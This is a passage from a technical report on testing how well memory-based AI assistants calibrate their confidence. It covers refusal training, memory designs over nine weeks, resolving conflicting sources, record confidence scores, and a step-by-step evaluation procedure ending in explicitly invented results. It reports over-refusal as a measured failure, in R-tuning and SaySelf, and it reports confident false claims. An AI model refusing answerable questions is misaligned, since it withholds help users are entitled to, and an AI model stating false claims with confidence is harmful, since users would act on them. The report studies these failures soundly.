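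Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by training on one dataset and evaluating on the others, but they reported no ECE for those tests, so it is unknown whether the calibration gains hold on new data. The balance of right and wrong answers didn't always transfer. A model trained on TriviaQA gave 9.7 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 on Natural Questions, but 1.4 fewer right answers than wrong ones per 100 on HotpotQA.

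Zhou and colleagues found that refusal training can also make a model worse at using good evidence. One common method, R-tuning, teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, without showing it any documents. When Qwen was given ten unsupportive documents, R-tuning nearly doubled its over-refusal rate, from 36% to 68%. Training with unsupportive documents in the prompt reduced the rate to 27%. But when one of the ten documents supported the answer, that model refused 23% of questions, while the original model refused none.

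Their alternative is to measure confidence with and without the documents and compare the results. If the model is confident without documents, the system can use that answer and ignore the retrieved text. It refuses only when neither source seems reliable. With ten unsupportive documents, the untrained model's over-refusal rate was 77% under a simple confidence cutoff and 28% under this method. The share of right answers and proper refusals rose from 44% to 52%. The method needs thresholds tuned on separate questions, and it suits only facts that a model could have learned in training.

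## How long-term memory changes confidence

An assistant that remembers months of conversation answers from records that its software wrote. The software extracts facts from each conversation, summarizes them and replaces old values with new ones. It also lets some facts expire and drops others to save space. The model that later answers a question usually sees only these records. If a record no longer shows that a fact was doubtful, the model can't allow for that doubt when it states its confidence.

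### From a hedged remark to a flat record

In the dentist example, suppose the user says, "They might move my check-up to the 22nd, but nobody has confirmed it." The memory software shortens this to "Dentist check-up: Thursday 22 October" and marks the record for the 15th as replaced. A few days later the user asks when the check-up is. The model finds one current record with a clear date, answers "Thursday 22 October" and states 95% confidence. That confidence would be reasonable if the user had been sure of the new date, but the record omits her warning that it was unconfirmed.

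Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that memory tools rewrote hedged remarks as flat facts, while a store that saved each remark word for word kept the hedge.

Losing hedges mainly harms discrimination. Suppose 20 of 100 records come from hedged remarks, which are right 60% of the time, and 80 come from firm statements, which are right 95% of the time. If the records keep the hedges, a model that reads every record correctly can state 60% confidence for the hedged ones and 95% for the others, which gives an AUROC of about 0.77. Without the hedges, all 100 records look alike. Rescaling could still bring ECE to zero by setting every confidence to 88%, the overall accuracy, but AUROC would be 0.5.

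Memory software can also replace a statement that is still true. In one case Spencer describes, the software filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and when the user caught a cold, the cold replaced the allergy. If the user then asked what she was allergic to, the assistant might reply with high confidence that it had no record of any allergies. FR-Bank often made the opposite error, described earlier, of leaving an obsolete statement active.

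### Memory designs over nine weeks

Spencer tested how different designs perform as a history grows. In the scripted lives described earlier, each fact is true for a specified period, so the script gives the correct answer for any week. This avoids the kind of wrong reference answers that the LoCoMo audit found.

The test covers five designs:

- **Curated map.** A language model maintains a summary of limited size and drops lower-priority material when it runs out of room.
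- **Similarity search.** The system keeps every record and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question.
- **Graph.** The system stores people and things as linked facts, along with the source of each fact.
- **Compiled graph.** A program converts the graph into a summary by fixed rules.
- **Layered system.** A language model writes a summary from the graph and a set of dated event records, and the system also searches the graph for each question.

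Spencer tested all five memory designs on short histories from 14 invented users. The compiled graph was the least accurate, at 89.5%, and Spencer left it out of the longer test. That test covered six new users over nine weeks, with 108 questions at each of three checkpoints and three runs of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers for every design, so differences in the results come from what the memory supplied.

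| | All questions, week 3 | All questions, week 9 | Questions about the earliest facts, week 3 | Questions about the earliest facts, week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2% | 78.4% | 96.3% | 72.2% |
| Similarity search | 75.3% | 74.7% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Graph | 75.9% | 90.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Layered system | 80.2% | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |

The curated map led at week 3 but had fallen well behind by week 9 because it had dropped old facts. Similarity search kept every record, but newer records on similar subjects displaced the old ones in its results.

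This affects calibration even if the answering model never changes. An assistant that used the curated map and stated 96% confidence on early facts would be well calibrated at week 3 and 24 points overconfident at week 9. A rescaling rule fitted at week 3 would have the same problem. The map's overall accuracy fell by less than 3 points, so monitoring it would give little warning.

Many errors also seem to begin when the software writes a record. For 11 of the short-history users, Spencer compared the stored facts with the script. One writing method stored 84.5% of the facts correctly and the other stored 74.6%. When a fact was distorted or missing, the system got the question about it wrong 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the fact was stored correctly. Distorted or missing facts accounted for 79% of the wrong answers.

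Ideally, the model's confidence would therefore be about 76% on questions that depend on a flawed record and 98% on the rest. But the answering model can't easily tell which questions are which, because a distorted fact looks like any other. The link between flawed records and wrong answers may also be weaker than these figures suggest, because some facts are hard both to record and to answer questions about, and the same language model checked the records and graded the answers.

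### Why accuracy did not bring caution

Over the three checkpoints, the layered system was the most accurate of the four designs, with 132 wrong answers out of 972. It also gave the least warning of its errors, since 124 of the wrong answers (93.9%) were specific false claims and only 8 were refusals. Similarity search, the least accurate design, gave 263 wrong answers, of which 165 (62.7%) were false claims and 98 were refusals.

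Spencer describes the 8 as abstentions "in 972 answers", but the program that counted them examined only the answers that the judge had marked wrong. The count therefore leaves out correct refusals of the test's unanswerable questions. The 8 and the 98 are over-refusals, so a low number is good. The layered system should have refused instead of making its 124 false claims.

The layered system made 131 fewer errors than similarity search, with 90 fewer over-refusals but only 41 fewer false claims. A likely reason is that a model refuses mostly when the retrieved records contain nothing on the subject, which happens less often with a better memory. The remaining errors come from records that are on the right subject but contain a wrong detail, or from misreading a good record, and neither gives the model an obvious reason to refuse.

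Results from a second judge, DeepSeek V3.2, support this explanation. Spencer had it grade all the answers again, including a set Haiku gave after reading the whole history instead of a memory.

| | Accuracy, first judge | False claims as a share of errors, first judge | Accuracy, second judge | False claims as a share of errors, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 85.7% | not given | 79.7% | about 89% |
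| Layered system | 86.4% | 93.9% | 72.4% | 85.4% |
| Graph | 81.8% | 83.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Curated map | 79.7% | 72.1% | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| Similarity search | 72.9% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |

With the second judge, the share of errors that are false claims rises with accuracy in every row. It is highest when the model reads the original conversation, where no software has removed any hedges or details, so rewriting can't be the whole cause. When Haiku has plenty of relevant text, it seems to answer even when its answer is wrong.

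The layered system is still the better choice where errors do serious harm. A scoring rule like those in the section on refusal could give 1 point for a right answer or correct refusal, 0 for an over-refusal and −4 for a false claim. Under that rule, the layered system would average 0.35 points per question and similarity search 0.05. With the stricter second judge, the averages would be −0.22 and −0.34. Either system would need a further check on its answers at that penalty.

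The study measured the wording of answers, not stated confidence. Haiku never gave a probability, and if asked, it might have stated only 40% confidence in a false claim it had worded flatly. Wording and stated confidence can differ considerably, as they did in the Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The counting method is also crude, because a program looked for phrases such as "don't know" in each wrong answer and would count "I don't know, but probably Tuesday" as a refusal.

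### Learning which source to trust

Some assistants will draw on several sources that disagree about the user. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, invented 480 people and created five sources for the same 30 days of each person's life: a profile, a planner, daily self-reports, an objective log and a device log. The planner is too optimistic, the self-reports exaggerate sleep and exercise but understate working hours, and both logs have gaps. Each of 18 questions has three or four possible answers, and a system can also skip the question. These conflicts, unlike those in TANGLE, have correct answers, which the researchers can calculate from the script.

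In the paper's most accurate system, a language model only extracts each source's answer to the question. A small statistical program, called a resolver, then combines the answers. The resolver learned how each source tends to distort the facts by training on 216 other invented people whose true behavior it was given.

For example, one person's planner indicates that she exercises often, while her device log indicates that she rarely does. The training data might show these patterns:

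| | Planner indicates "often" | Device log indicates "rarely" |
|---|---|---|
| People who rarely exercise | 50% | 80% |
| People who often exercise | 90% | 20% |

If the two kinds of people are equally common and the sources err independently, the odds of "rarely" to "often" are (0.5 × 0.8) to (0.9 × 0.2), or 0.40 to 0.18, so the resolver would give "rarely" a probability of 69%. It answers only if the leading option is ahead of the next one by a minimum margin, which the researchers set using a separate group of people.

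| | Accuracy when answering everything | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained resolver | 80.3% | 85.3% | 78.3% |
| Best language model on each measure | 70.0% | 71.0% | 95.4% |

The resolver's figures all describe the same system, so skipping questions raised its accuracy by 5 points. It would have answered about 62% of the skipped questions correctly. The language-model figures probably come from two different models, so the difference between 70.0% and 71.0% is not any one model's gain. Only GPT-5.4 skipped enough questions to bring coverage down to 95.4%, and other results in the paper put its accuracy without skipping slightly below 70.0%. The paper reports that skipping raised each language model's accuracy by less than 2 points.

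The resolver led by 14.3 points in selective accuracy and by 10.3 points when every system had to answer every question, so most of its advantage came from better decisions about which source to believe. Cleaner information doesn't explain the lead, because GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% when given the same extracted answers as the resolver.

Training on people whose true behavior was known explains much of the resolver's lead. Telling the language models how each source was biased raised their accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 points. The resolver also had an advantage in choosing what to skip, because it produced a probability that the researchers could compare with a tuned cutoff, while the language models gave only a yes-or-no decision. Asking the language models for a percentage and tuning a cutoff the same way might help, but the main comparison didn't include this.

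These results apply to invented people with regular biases. A real assistant rarely learns how much its user actually exercised, so such a resolver would be hard to train.

### Confidence attached to a record

The resolver calculates a probability for each question, while other systems score each stored record in advance. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) describes the Multimodal Memory Agent, which estimates a record's reliability from the credibility of its source, its age and its agreement with other records. The agent combines this estimate with the record's relevance to the question, so that it relies less on outdated or disputed records.

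This would help in the original dentist example. Both records came from the user, but the September one is older and conflicts with the October one, so it should get a lower score.

However, a memory's age and agreement between sources can both mislead. An allergy recorded three years ago is probably still true, while last week's note about a cold may not be, so a score that falls with age has to account for the kind of fact. In Spencer's test, the software classified only 75% of the test facts as having the expected permanence. Agreement is weak evidence when sources share a bias. In the test with five personal sources, a majority vote was right about 69% of the time, compared with 77.3% for choosing the most reliable source for each question.

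Stern and Nadel (2026), in *Drawing on Memory*, use a simpler rule. Their system stores each fact together with a "scene", an imagined picture that contains the same details. If a user raised $200 at a bake sale and ran a 5K race in 35 minutes, the scene might show a race bib and a church bulletin pinned to a corkboard. When answering, the model follows three instructions:

| What the search finds | Response |
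|---|---|
| A fact and its scene | Answer with high confidence |
| A fact without a scene | Answer with medium confidence |
| Nothing | Refuse |

Refusing to answer when nothing turns up makes sense for personal facts. The distinction between high and medium confidence is harder to justify. The system made up the scene itself and labels it "Not evidence", and it would make up a distorted scene for a distorted fact, so having a scene doesn't make the fact more likely to be true.

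The rule would also separate few answers from the rest, because 92% of stored conversations have scenes. Even if answers were right 80% of the time with a scene and 50% without one, and questions were spread evenly across the stored conversations, the AUROC would be only about 0.56. Scenes raised recall accuracy from 53.5% to 73.7% on 99 questions. That is a reason to store them, but it doesn't show that the confidence levels track correctness.

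The same system gives each conversation an evidence score, which partly reflects how directly the user stated a fact. That score might be a better basis for confidence than the scene, but a direct statement can still be uncertain, as with the remark about the 22nd.

### How accurate are record scores?

Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Downstream QA*, compared the confidence scores in a memory system's records with scripted values. They wrote 30 histories in which a fact develops over several documents, such as a company choosing a new database and then moving to it. After each document, the script specifies what the memory should contain and what confidence score the record should have. On average, the system's scores differed from the scripted values by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1.

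This differs from calibration error because the researchers chose the expected scores, and no one checked whether records with a score of 0.9 were right 90% of the time. It is also hard to tell whether 0.106 is good. The paper's examples include five expected scores, all between 0.80 and 0.95. A constant score of 0.90 would differ from those by only 0.03 on average. If the other expected scores are similar, the system did worse than a constant score would have.

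The way the system updates its scores may be part of the problem. A language model sets the first score, and each later observation that confirms the fact adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 1:

new score = min(old score + 0.1, 1)

If a user mentions the same rumor four times, its score could rise from 0.6 to 0.9 without any new evidence. The system counts how many different people support a fact, but the update formula doesn't use that number. The system's scores were least accurate in the histories with several authors, where the average error was 0.124.

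Contradictory evidence can also raise a score. The system has a rule to stop old documents from overwriting newer facts. If an older document arrives late and contradicts the record, the rule counts it as a confirmation, and the formula adds 0.1. In the dentist example, a delayed email giving the old Tuesday date would raise the score for Thursday, which is correct but not supported by the email.

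Toma and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the memory's contents with the accuracy of the answers produced from it. Over 330 comparisons, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.423. In about a fifth of the histories, one score was above 50% and the other below it. Sometimes the memory held the facts but the search missed them, and sometimes the answering model compensated for a poor memory. Even a perfectly accurate record score could therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

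### When a record's score fits the answer

A record's score estimates how likely the record is to be true, while confidence in an answer must also allow for errors in retrieval and reading. In the dentist example at the start, retrieval succeeds 90% of the time and reading 98%. At those rates, an answer from a record with an accurate score of 0.90 has only a 79% chance of being right. The score can be used as the confidence in an answer when retrieval and reading almost always succeed and someone has checked past scores against outcomes. This works for a question like "What is my sister's phone number?" if the store has a single, clearly labeled record of the number.

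Other questions don't fit this pattern. "How many times have I been to the dentist this year?" may depend on five records. If each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. "Am I free on Friday?" depends partly on appointments that the software never recorded, and a missing record has no score.

A record's score can also be lower than the confidence the answer deserves. A record with a 60% chance of having the exact time right may still support "some time in October" with 95% confidence. When a user asks for the original date of an appointment, the model should use the replaced record, even though its age and its conflict with a newer record would lower its score.

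Whether an assistant should act on a stored record depends on the stakes as well as the record's confidence score. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shipping address with a recorded confidence of 0.72, which the user supplied 60 days ago and nothing has contradicted. An assistant could reasonably use it to send routine printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

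Some invented costs show how this works. Suppose the address really does have a 28% chance of being wrong, not shipping costs £10, and a check costs £2 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The cheapest choice on average depends on the cost of sending the parcel to the wrong place:

| Cost of a wrong delivery | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about £21 | Ship without checking |
| About £21 to £170 | Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address |
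| Above about £170 | Don't ship |

At the highest costs even a successful check isn't enough, because about 4% of the addresses it confirms would still be wrong.

All of this depends on the 28% being accurate, so Wang and colleagues use a model's reported confidence as one of several inputs rather than as a probability. The others are the record's age, source and consistency with other records. They estimate the chance of error from these inputs by fitting to cases where they know whether the record was wrong.

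## Running a test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to test a personal assistant that answers from six months of its user's conversations. Memory software writes records from the conversations, a search returns the eight records closest to each question, and the model answers from those and states a confidence from 0 to 100. The developer wants software to hold back answers with low confidence, and wants the assistant to act without asking when confidence is high, for example by booking a taxi to the dentist.

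The tester can't tell from one user's records how well the assistant would serve anyone else, so they script the lives of 30 invented users and generate six months of conversation from each script, as Spencer did for shorter periods. The scripts also supply the right answers.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the system. Record the exact model, memory software, search settings and prompts, and change none of them until the test is over.
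2. Fix the standard of correctness. Here an answer is right if it agrees with the script and the user's conversations support it. A lucky guess counts as wrong, so ask for things with many possible answers, such as dates and prices, and avoid yes-or-no questions.
3. Split the users. Use ten of them to choose prompts, cutoffs and rescaling rules, and keep the other 20 for the test.
4. Write the questions. Each test user gets ten answerable questions, five unsupportable ones (one of each kind described earlier) and five private facts. Ask for each private fact twice, once as a person who may know it and once as a person who may not.
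5. Build four versions of the evidence for each answerable question, as in the table below. Edit the conversations and let the memory software write its records again, so that the test includes writing errors.
6. Write down the main comparisons before running anything on the test users.
7. Run a forced pass. Put every question in a new conversation, with a prompt that requires an answer followed by a confidence and doesn't mention refusal. Save the records that the search returned.
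8. Run a free pass. Ask again in a new conversation with the same records, this time allowing refusal and stating what an error costs. The forced pass already holds a best guess for every question the model now refuses. For the private facts, also ask how likely it is that the assistant should withhold the answer from this person.
9. Disconnect the store and repeat both passes on the answerable questions. Report separately any questions the model still gets right.
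10. Grade the answers blind. Remove the confidence and the name of the store version, shuffle the answers and only then grade them.
11. Report each group of questions and each store version separately, with the number of answers, accuracy, average confidence, AUROC and refusals.

| Version | What the user said about the dentist |
|---|---|
| Present | The appointment is on Thursday 15 October at 15:30. |
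| Diluted | The same, plus ten remarks about dentists and teeth that don't give the date. |
| Contradicted | The same, plus an earlier remark that gave Tuesday 13 October. The dates of the two remarks show which is current. |
| Removed | Nothing about the appointment. |

A single history can include one fact and omit another, so four histories per user are enough. To remove a fact for a matched test, the tester needs to delete the remark that answers the question and then check that nothing else in the history reveals it. Tan and colleagues made a harder variant of HotpotQA for which they deleted two sources at random from each question. This method suits training, but it removes needed evidence in some cases and irrelevant text in others.

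For the pass in which the model may refuse to answer, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) has a convenient version of the penalty rule described earlier. A right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong answer loses t points and a refusal earns nothing, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at t.

The test takes about 2,800 calls to the model, which is little work compared with checking the grades by hand. Feng and colleagues reduced the checking when they tested their own grader on 998 answers. They labeled all 167 answers on which it disagreed with any of three model judges, and a random 233 of the other 831. They weighted each answer in the random sample by about 3.6 on average, so that it also represented answers nobody had checked. Labeling only the disagreements would have missed every error that all the graders shared. Two annotators worked independently and saw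 only the question and the answer, and a third settled the 44 cases where they disagreed.

### Why pooling the groups misleads

Suppose a tester asks 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. The assistant gets 80 of the answerable questions right and states 90% confidence on all 100. It gets every unanswerable question wrong and states 40% confidence on each. AUROC is about 0.92 over all 200 answers but 0.5 over the answerable questions alone, because the right and wrong answers to those have the same confidence.

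The 80 right and 120 wrong answers form 9,600 pairs. In 8,000 of them the wrong answer belongs to an unanswerable question, so the right answer has the higher confidence. The other 1,600 pairs are ties. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes pooled AUROC as a weighted average, which for these two groups is

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

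where λ is the share of pairs whose two answers belong to the same group. Here that gives 1/6 × 0.5 + 5/6 × 1, or 0.92.

The tester's choice of questions determines λ. With only ten unanswerable questions, the same assistant would have a pooled AUROC of 0.67. Its ECE would fall from 0.25 to 0.13, although it would still be overconfident by 10 points on answerable questions and 40 points on unanswerable ones.

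The assistant does usefully state lower confidence when the store holds no answer. A cutoff at 50% would stop all 100 of its answers to unanswerable questions, but none of its 20 errors on answerable ones. A user who saw only the 0.92 would expect the cutoff to catch most of those errors.

Published results have changed just as much when researchers separated the groups. Bulut reconstructed an experiment in which a probe used a model's internal state after the first four tokens of an attempt at a problem to predict whether the attempt would succeed. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but it was 0.496 between attempts at the same problem, so the probe had probably learned which problems were hard. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a score based on token probabilities had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for answers to the same question. About 99% of the pairs used to calculate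 the pooled figure were answers to different questions.

Pooling questions from different sets can also change which method looks best. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, compared confidence measures on four sets of questions about images and sound. For one small model, asking it to check its own answer scored higher than the paper's own measure on the pooled questions (0.698 versus 0.650), but slightly lower when scores were averaged over the four sets (0.656 versus 0.660).

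The pooled figure is sometimes too low. Mullick and Tüzün gave their name lookup one extra clue, a count of outdated records. The lookup scored 0.79 over all items, but 0.89 when they compared only two versions of the same question, one with a valid record and one with an outdated record. The tester can make a similar comparison for the assistant by using the four store versions to check, for each question, whether confidence was higher with the evidence present than with it removed.

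Reporting results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions also reveals a system that simply refuses too often. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) tested several training methods on 88 answerable and 158 unanswerable questions. One method, SaySelf, had the highest refusal rate on the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy and calibration on the answerable ones were much worse. Because nearly two thirds of the questions were unanswerable, a single score for all 246 could have favored it.

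### How many questions to ask

If n independent answers have accuracy a, the 95% margin of error on that accuracy is roughly

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

For 50 answers at 80% accuracy, the margin is about 11 points either way. An assistant that stated 90% on all of them might be 10 points overconfident or perfectly calibrated, and the test couldn't tell which. The margin shrinks slowly as the test grows:

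| Answers at 80% accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 400 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |

These figures apply to each group separately. A test with 1,000 questions and 20 groups has only 50 answers per group.

The formula is also unreliable for small tests, and *Position* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if all 50 answers are right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the assistant could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval gives a much more sensible range of 93% to 100%.

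Estimating AUROC takes even more data because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of wrong answers, and fifty answers at 80% accuracy include only ten. If their AUROC is 0.70, a standard approximation puts the margin of error at about 0.17, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.53 (barely above chance) to 0.87 (very good). With 200 answers at the same accuracy, the margin is about 0.08.

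### When answers are related

All of these margins assume that the answers are independent, but answers about the same user are not. If the memory software does badly with a user who often changes plans, it may get several of that user's questions wrong. With ten questions for each of 20 users, and a correlation of 0.1 between the results for any two questions about the same user, 200 answers carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. The margin rises from 5.5 points to about 7.6.

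The tester can allow for this by resampling whole users. Software draws 20 users at random from the 20 in the test, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers for each user drawn. It recalculates the measure and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

When questions come from shared documents instead of users, the tester should resample the documents. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models respond to misleading text, does this for a sample of 200 questions from 154 sources. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, also treats repeated answers to one question as a single unit, because counting them as independent makes the interval too narrow. In the four-version test, the versions of a question must stay together, which resampling by user does automatically.

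Resampling works poorly when there are only a few users. In *Position*'s simulations with related questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave accurate intervals at every sample size. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) also recommends explicit models, which can estimate how hard each question is and how much each source of variation contributes. With records from only one real user, no method can estimate how results would vary between users.

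Rerunning the same questions doesn't solve the problem either. Ghinassi and colleagues repeated their evaluation 100 times with different random splits and ways of breaking ties, and the results hardly changed. The uncertainty from the choice of questions was about ten times larger than the variation between repeats.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

The test of the assistant produces dozens of numbers, and some will look interesting by chance. If nothing differs, a tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. To limit this risk, *MisleadQA* names two main comparisons and gives them stricter 97.5% intervals, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in either to about 5%. It labels all its other intervals exploratory. The *evalci* library instead corrects for every comparison between models, including those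 a tester might prefer not to report.

The assistant's test could have two main comparisons, both directly relevant to the developer's plans. The first would be how much less accurate the high-confidence answers are when an older record contradicts the current one. The second would be whether AUROC is above 0.6 when the evidence is present.

It also helps to record a prediction before each run. Mullick and Tüzün did this for each of their tests, and 34 of their 106 predictions were wrong. Without the written record, it would be easy to describe those results afterwards as expected.

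To claim that two results are equivalent, a tester needs to fix a margin in advance, meaning the largest difference that would still count as equivalent. In a planned test, Bulut found that adding signals from the start of a model's attempt changed AUROC by 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.167. That interval includes a sizable gain, so the result doesn't show that the signals are useless. Mullick and Tüzün set a margin of 0.05 for some of their comparisons. With that margin, a tester can claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within it.

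### Missing confidences

Models sometimes give no readable confidence, and how software handles those answers can create an impressive result. In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) studied models that answer questions with tools such as a search engine. The models rated their confidence in each tool they used, and software averaged the ratings for each question. When the software couldn't find any tool use in a response, it set the confidence to zero.

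On a set of PopQA questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to answer most of the time and got 6.4% right. Most of its responses therefore counted as wrong answers with zero confidence, and its ECE was 0.010, the lowest in the study. On a different set of questions, where it got 47.7% right, its ECE was 0.451. Shen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the PopQA result misleadingly makes the model look "perfectly" calibrated.

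The error disadvantaged the proposed method, which had an ECE of 0.087 on the same questions. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the method reduced average ECE by 21.6%. Leaving out the affected combination raises the reduction to about 25%.

Other researchers handle missing or unusable output in different ways. Kim and Kang drop responses they can't parse, which made up at most about 10% of responses in any setting. Berman and Deng count truncated, badly formatted and missing answers as refusals, while *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts empty or truncated answers as errors.

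How the tester handles answers with no readable confidence can change ECE a great deal. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence on 80 answers, of which 60 are right, and gives no readable confidence on another 20, all of them wrong. ECE is 0.15 if the tester drops those 20, 0.12 if their confidence is set to zero and 0.22 if it is set to 50%. The best approach is to ask once more for a number in the required format, then report how many answers still lack one and how accurate those answers were.

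A scaling error can also distort the results. In one of Tran's older output files, confidences that were already between 0 and 1 had been divided by 100. The file listed an ECE of 0.582 before the user pushed a wrong answer and 0.435 afterwards, but the correct figures were 0.50 and 0.38. The extra division makes every confidence almost zero, so ECE nearly equals accuracy, which was 59% before the push and 44% after. Printing the lowest and highest confidence in the file before calculating anything would catch the error.

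### Other faults and how to check for them

**Prompt wording.** A model may state a different confidence when the request changes slightly. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two wordings on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the two sets of confidences correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with or without web search. These correlations suggest that the answers kept a similar order, but they don't show whether calibration changed, because correlation ignores the level of confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that stated confidence was more stable when the prompt for the answer changed (0.986 on its scale) than when the prompt for the confidence changed (0.913). Dai and Wang showed that the confidence scale also matters. The tester should choose one wording and scale on the development users, then run two alternatives on part of the test and report average confidence, ECE and AUROC for each.

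**The order of answer and confidence.** *CALIBER* (2026) notes that confidence stated before the model reasons estimates whether it can solve the problem, while confidence stated after the answer estimates whether that particular answer is right. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence stated before and after answering in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones in nearly all settings. The improvement was usually modest and was largest in mathematics. The models had no store to search in those tests. Timing could matter more for the assistant, because confidence stated before retrieval can't reflect what the search found. The tester should always ask for confidence after the answer, and should never compare two systems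 that state it at different points.

Moving the gold passage changed Llama's AUROC in the study by Liu and colleagues. If the key record tends to come first in one version of the store and last in another, a tester could mistake an effect of position for an effect of the evidence. To tell the two apart, the tester should run a sample of questions with the key record first, in the middle and last. The main test should keep the order the real system uses, and the tester should record where the key record appeared.

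**A judge from the same model family** as the answering model may share its mistakes or prefer its phrasing, which would raise measured accuracy and hide overconfidence. Spencer used a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the conversations. The size of the effect for memory questions is unclear. Spencer's second judge gave lower scores, but it may simply have been stricter. The tester should use a second judge from another family and grade a sample of the answers by hand, including some on which the judges agree.

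A confidence cutoff chosen on the test data can look good by chance. If 80% of answers are right and confidence is unrelated to correctness, ten answers kept by a cutoff have an 11% chance of all being right. A tester who tries many cutoffs will probably find one that looks good. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their memory study by choosing decision settings on development data and using the test data only for evaluation.

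Rescaling should also be fitted on questions outside the test set. In their main results, Ghinassi and colleagues rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores among the test answers. They note that a working system couldn't do this because it doesn't have its future answers. When they fitted Platt scaling on separate questions instead, the largest ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.07, and most of the large differences between methods disappeared.

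### An invented set of results

All the numbers in this section are invented to show how a tester might interpret a finished test of the assistant. This assistant states only 95%, 70% or 10% confidence. The results are from the forced pass, except for the refusals in the last column.

| Invented results | Questions | Right | Average confidence | AUROC | Refused in free pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
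| Evidence present | 200 | 85% | 86% | 0.78 | 12 |
| Evidence diluted | 200 | 78% | 80% | 0.76 | 22 |
| Evidence contradicted | 200 | 65% | 83% | 0.59 | 16 |
| Evidence removed | 200 | 0% | 30% | None | 150 |
| Written as unsupportable | 100 | 0% | 38% | None | 58 |
| Store disconnected | 200 | 1% | 12% | Too few right | 194 |

Resampling by user gives margins of error of up to 9 points for the accuracies and about 0.09 for the AUROCs. The assistant got only two questions right with the store disconnected, so knowledge in its weights explains almost none of its success.

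The next table shows how many answers were right at each stated confidence.

| Invented results | 95% | 70% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence present | 141 of 150 | 27 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Evidence diluted | 117 of 130 | 33 of 50 | 5 of 20 |
| Evidence contradicted | 98 of 140 | 28 of 45 | 4 of 15 |
| Evidence removed | 0 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 140 |
| Written as unsupportable | 0 of 14 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 60 |

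The developer can use the stated confidence to hold back weak answers. The tester had used the development users to set a cutoff of 50%, which holds back only the answers given with 10% confidence. On the test users, the cutoff holds back 200 of the 300 guesses at questions the store can't answer, but also 11 of the 455 right answers. The model's own refusals in the free pass work about as well. They prevent 208 of the 300 guesses and withhold answers to 50 of the 600 answerable questions, compared with 45 for the cutoff.

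The results don't justify letting the assistant book taxis on its own. When the store also held an older date, 42 of the 140 answers given with 95% confidence were wrong (30%), compared with 6% when nothing contradicted the current record. This 24-point difference, one of the two planned comparisons, has a 97.5% interval of 13 to 35 points. Changed appointments are the ones for which an automatic booking would send the taxi on the wrong day.

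Pooling the four store versions would have hidden this. The pooled AUROC is 0.83, higher than for any single version, largely because the assistant is less confident when the evidence is missing.

Showing 95% is reasonable for some users and misleading for others. If 70% of a user's questions resemble the present version, 15% the diluted one, 5% the contradicted one and 10% the removed one, about 91% of the answers stated at 95% would be right. For someone who often changes plans, the shares might be 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%, and only 85% of those answers would be right. A single rescaling rule can't suit both users. The developer could show "probably right" instead of a percentage, or estimate the shares from real questions before rescaling the 95%.

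The private facts need a separate judgment. The assistant's average confidence in the fact was 94% whether or not the person asking was entitled to know it, so this number can't protect privacy. Its stated probability that it should withhold the fact was more informative:

| Invented results | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should withhold (100 questions) | 68 | 12 | 20 |
| Should share (100 questions) | 6 | 14 | 80 |

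The AUROC is 0.84, but if software withheld every fact with a probability of 50% or more, the assistant would still reveal 20 of the 100 facts it should keep private and refuse 20 of the 100 requests it should answer. The developer could use the probabilities to send doubtful requests to the user for approval, but shouldn't rely on them as the only safeguard.

A promising fix for the taxi bookings is to have software compare the retrieved records and ask the user to confirm whenever the records show different dates. The developer would then have to test the new version on new scripted users, because the fix is based on the results for these 20.
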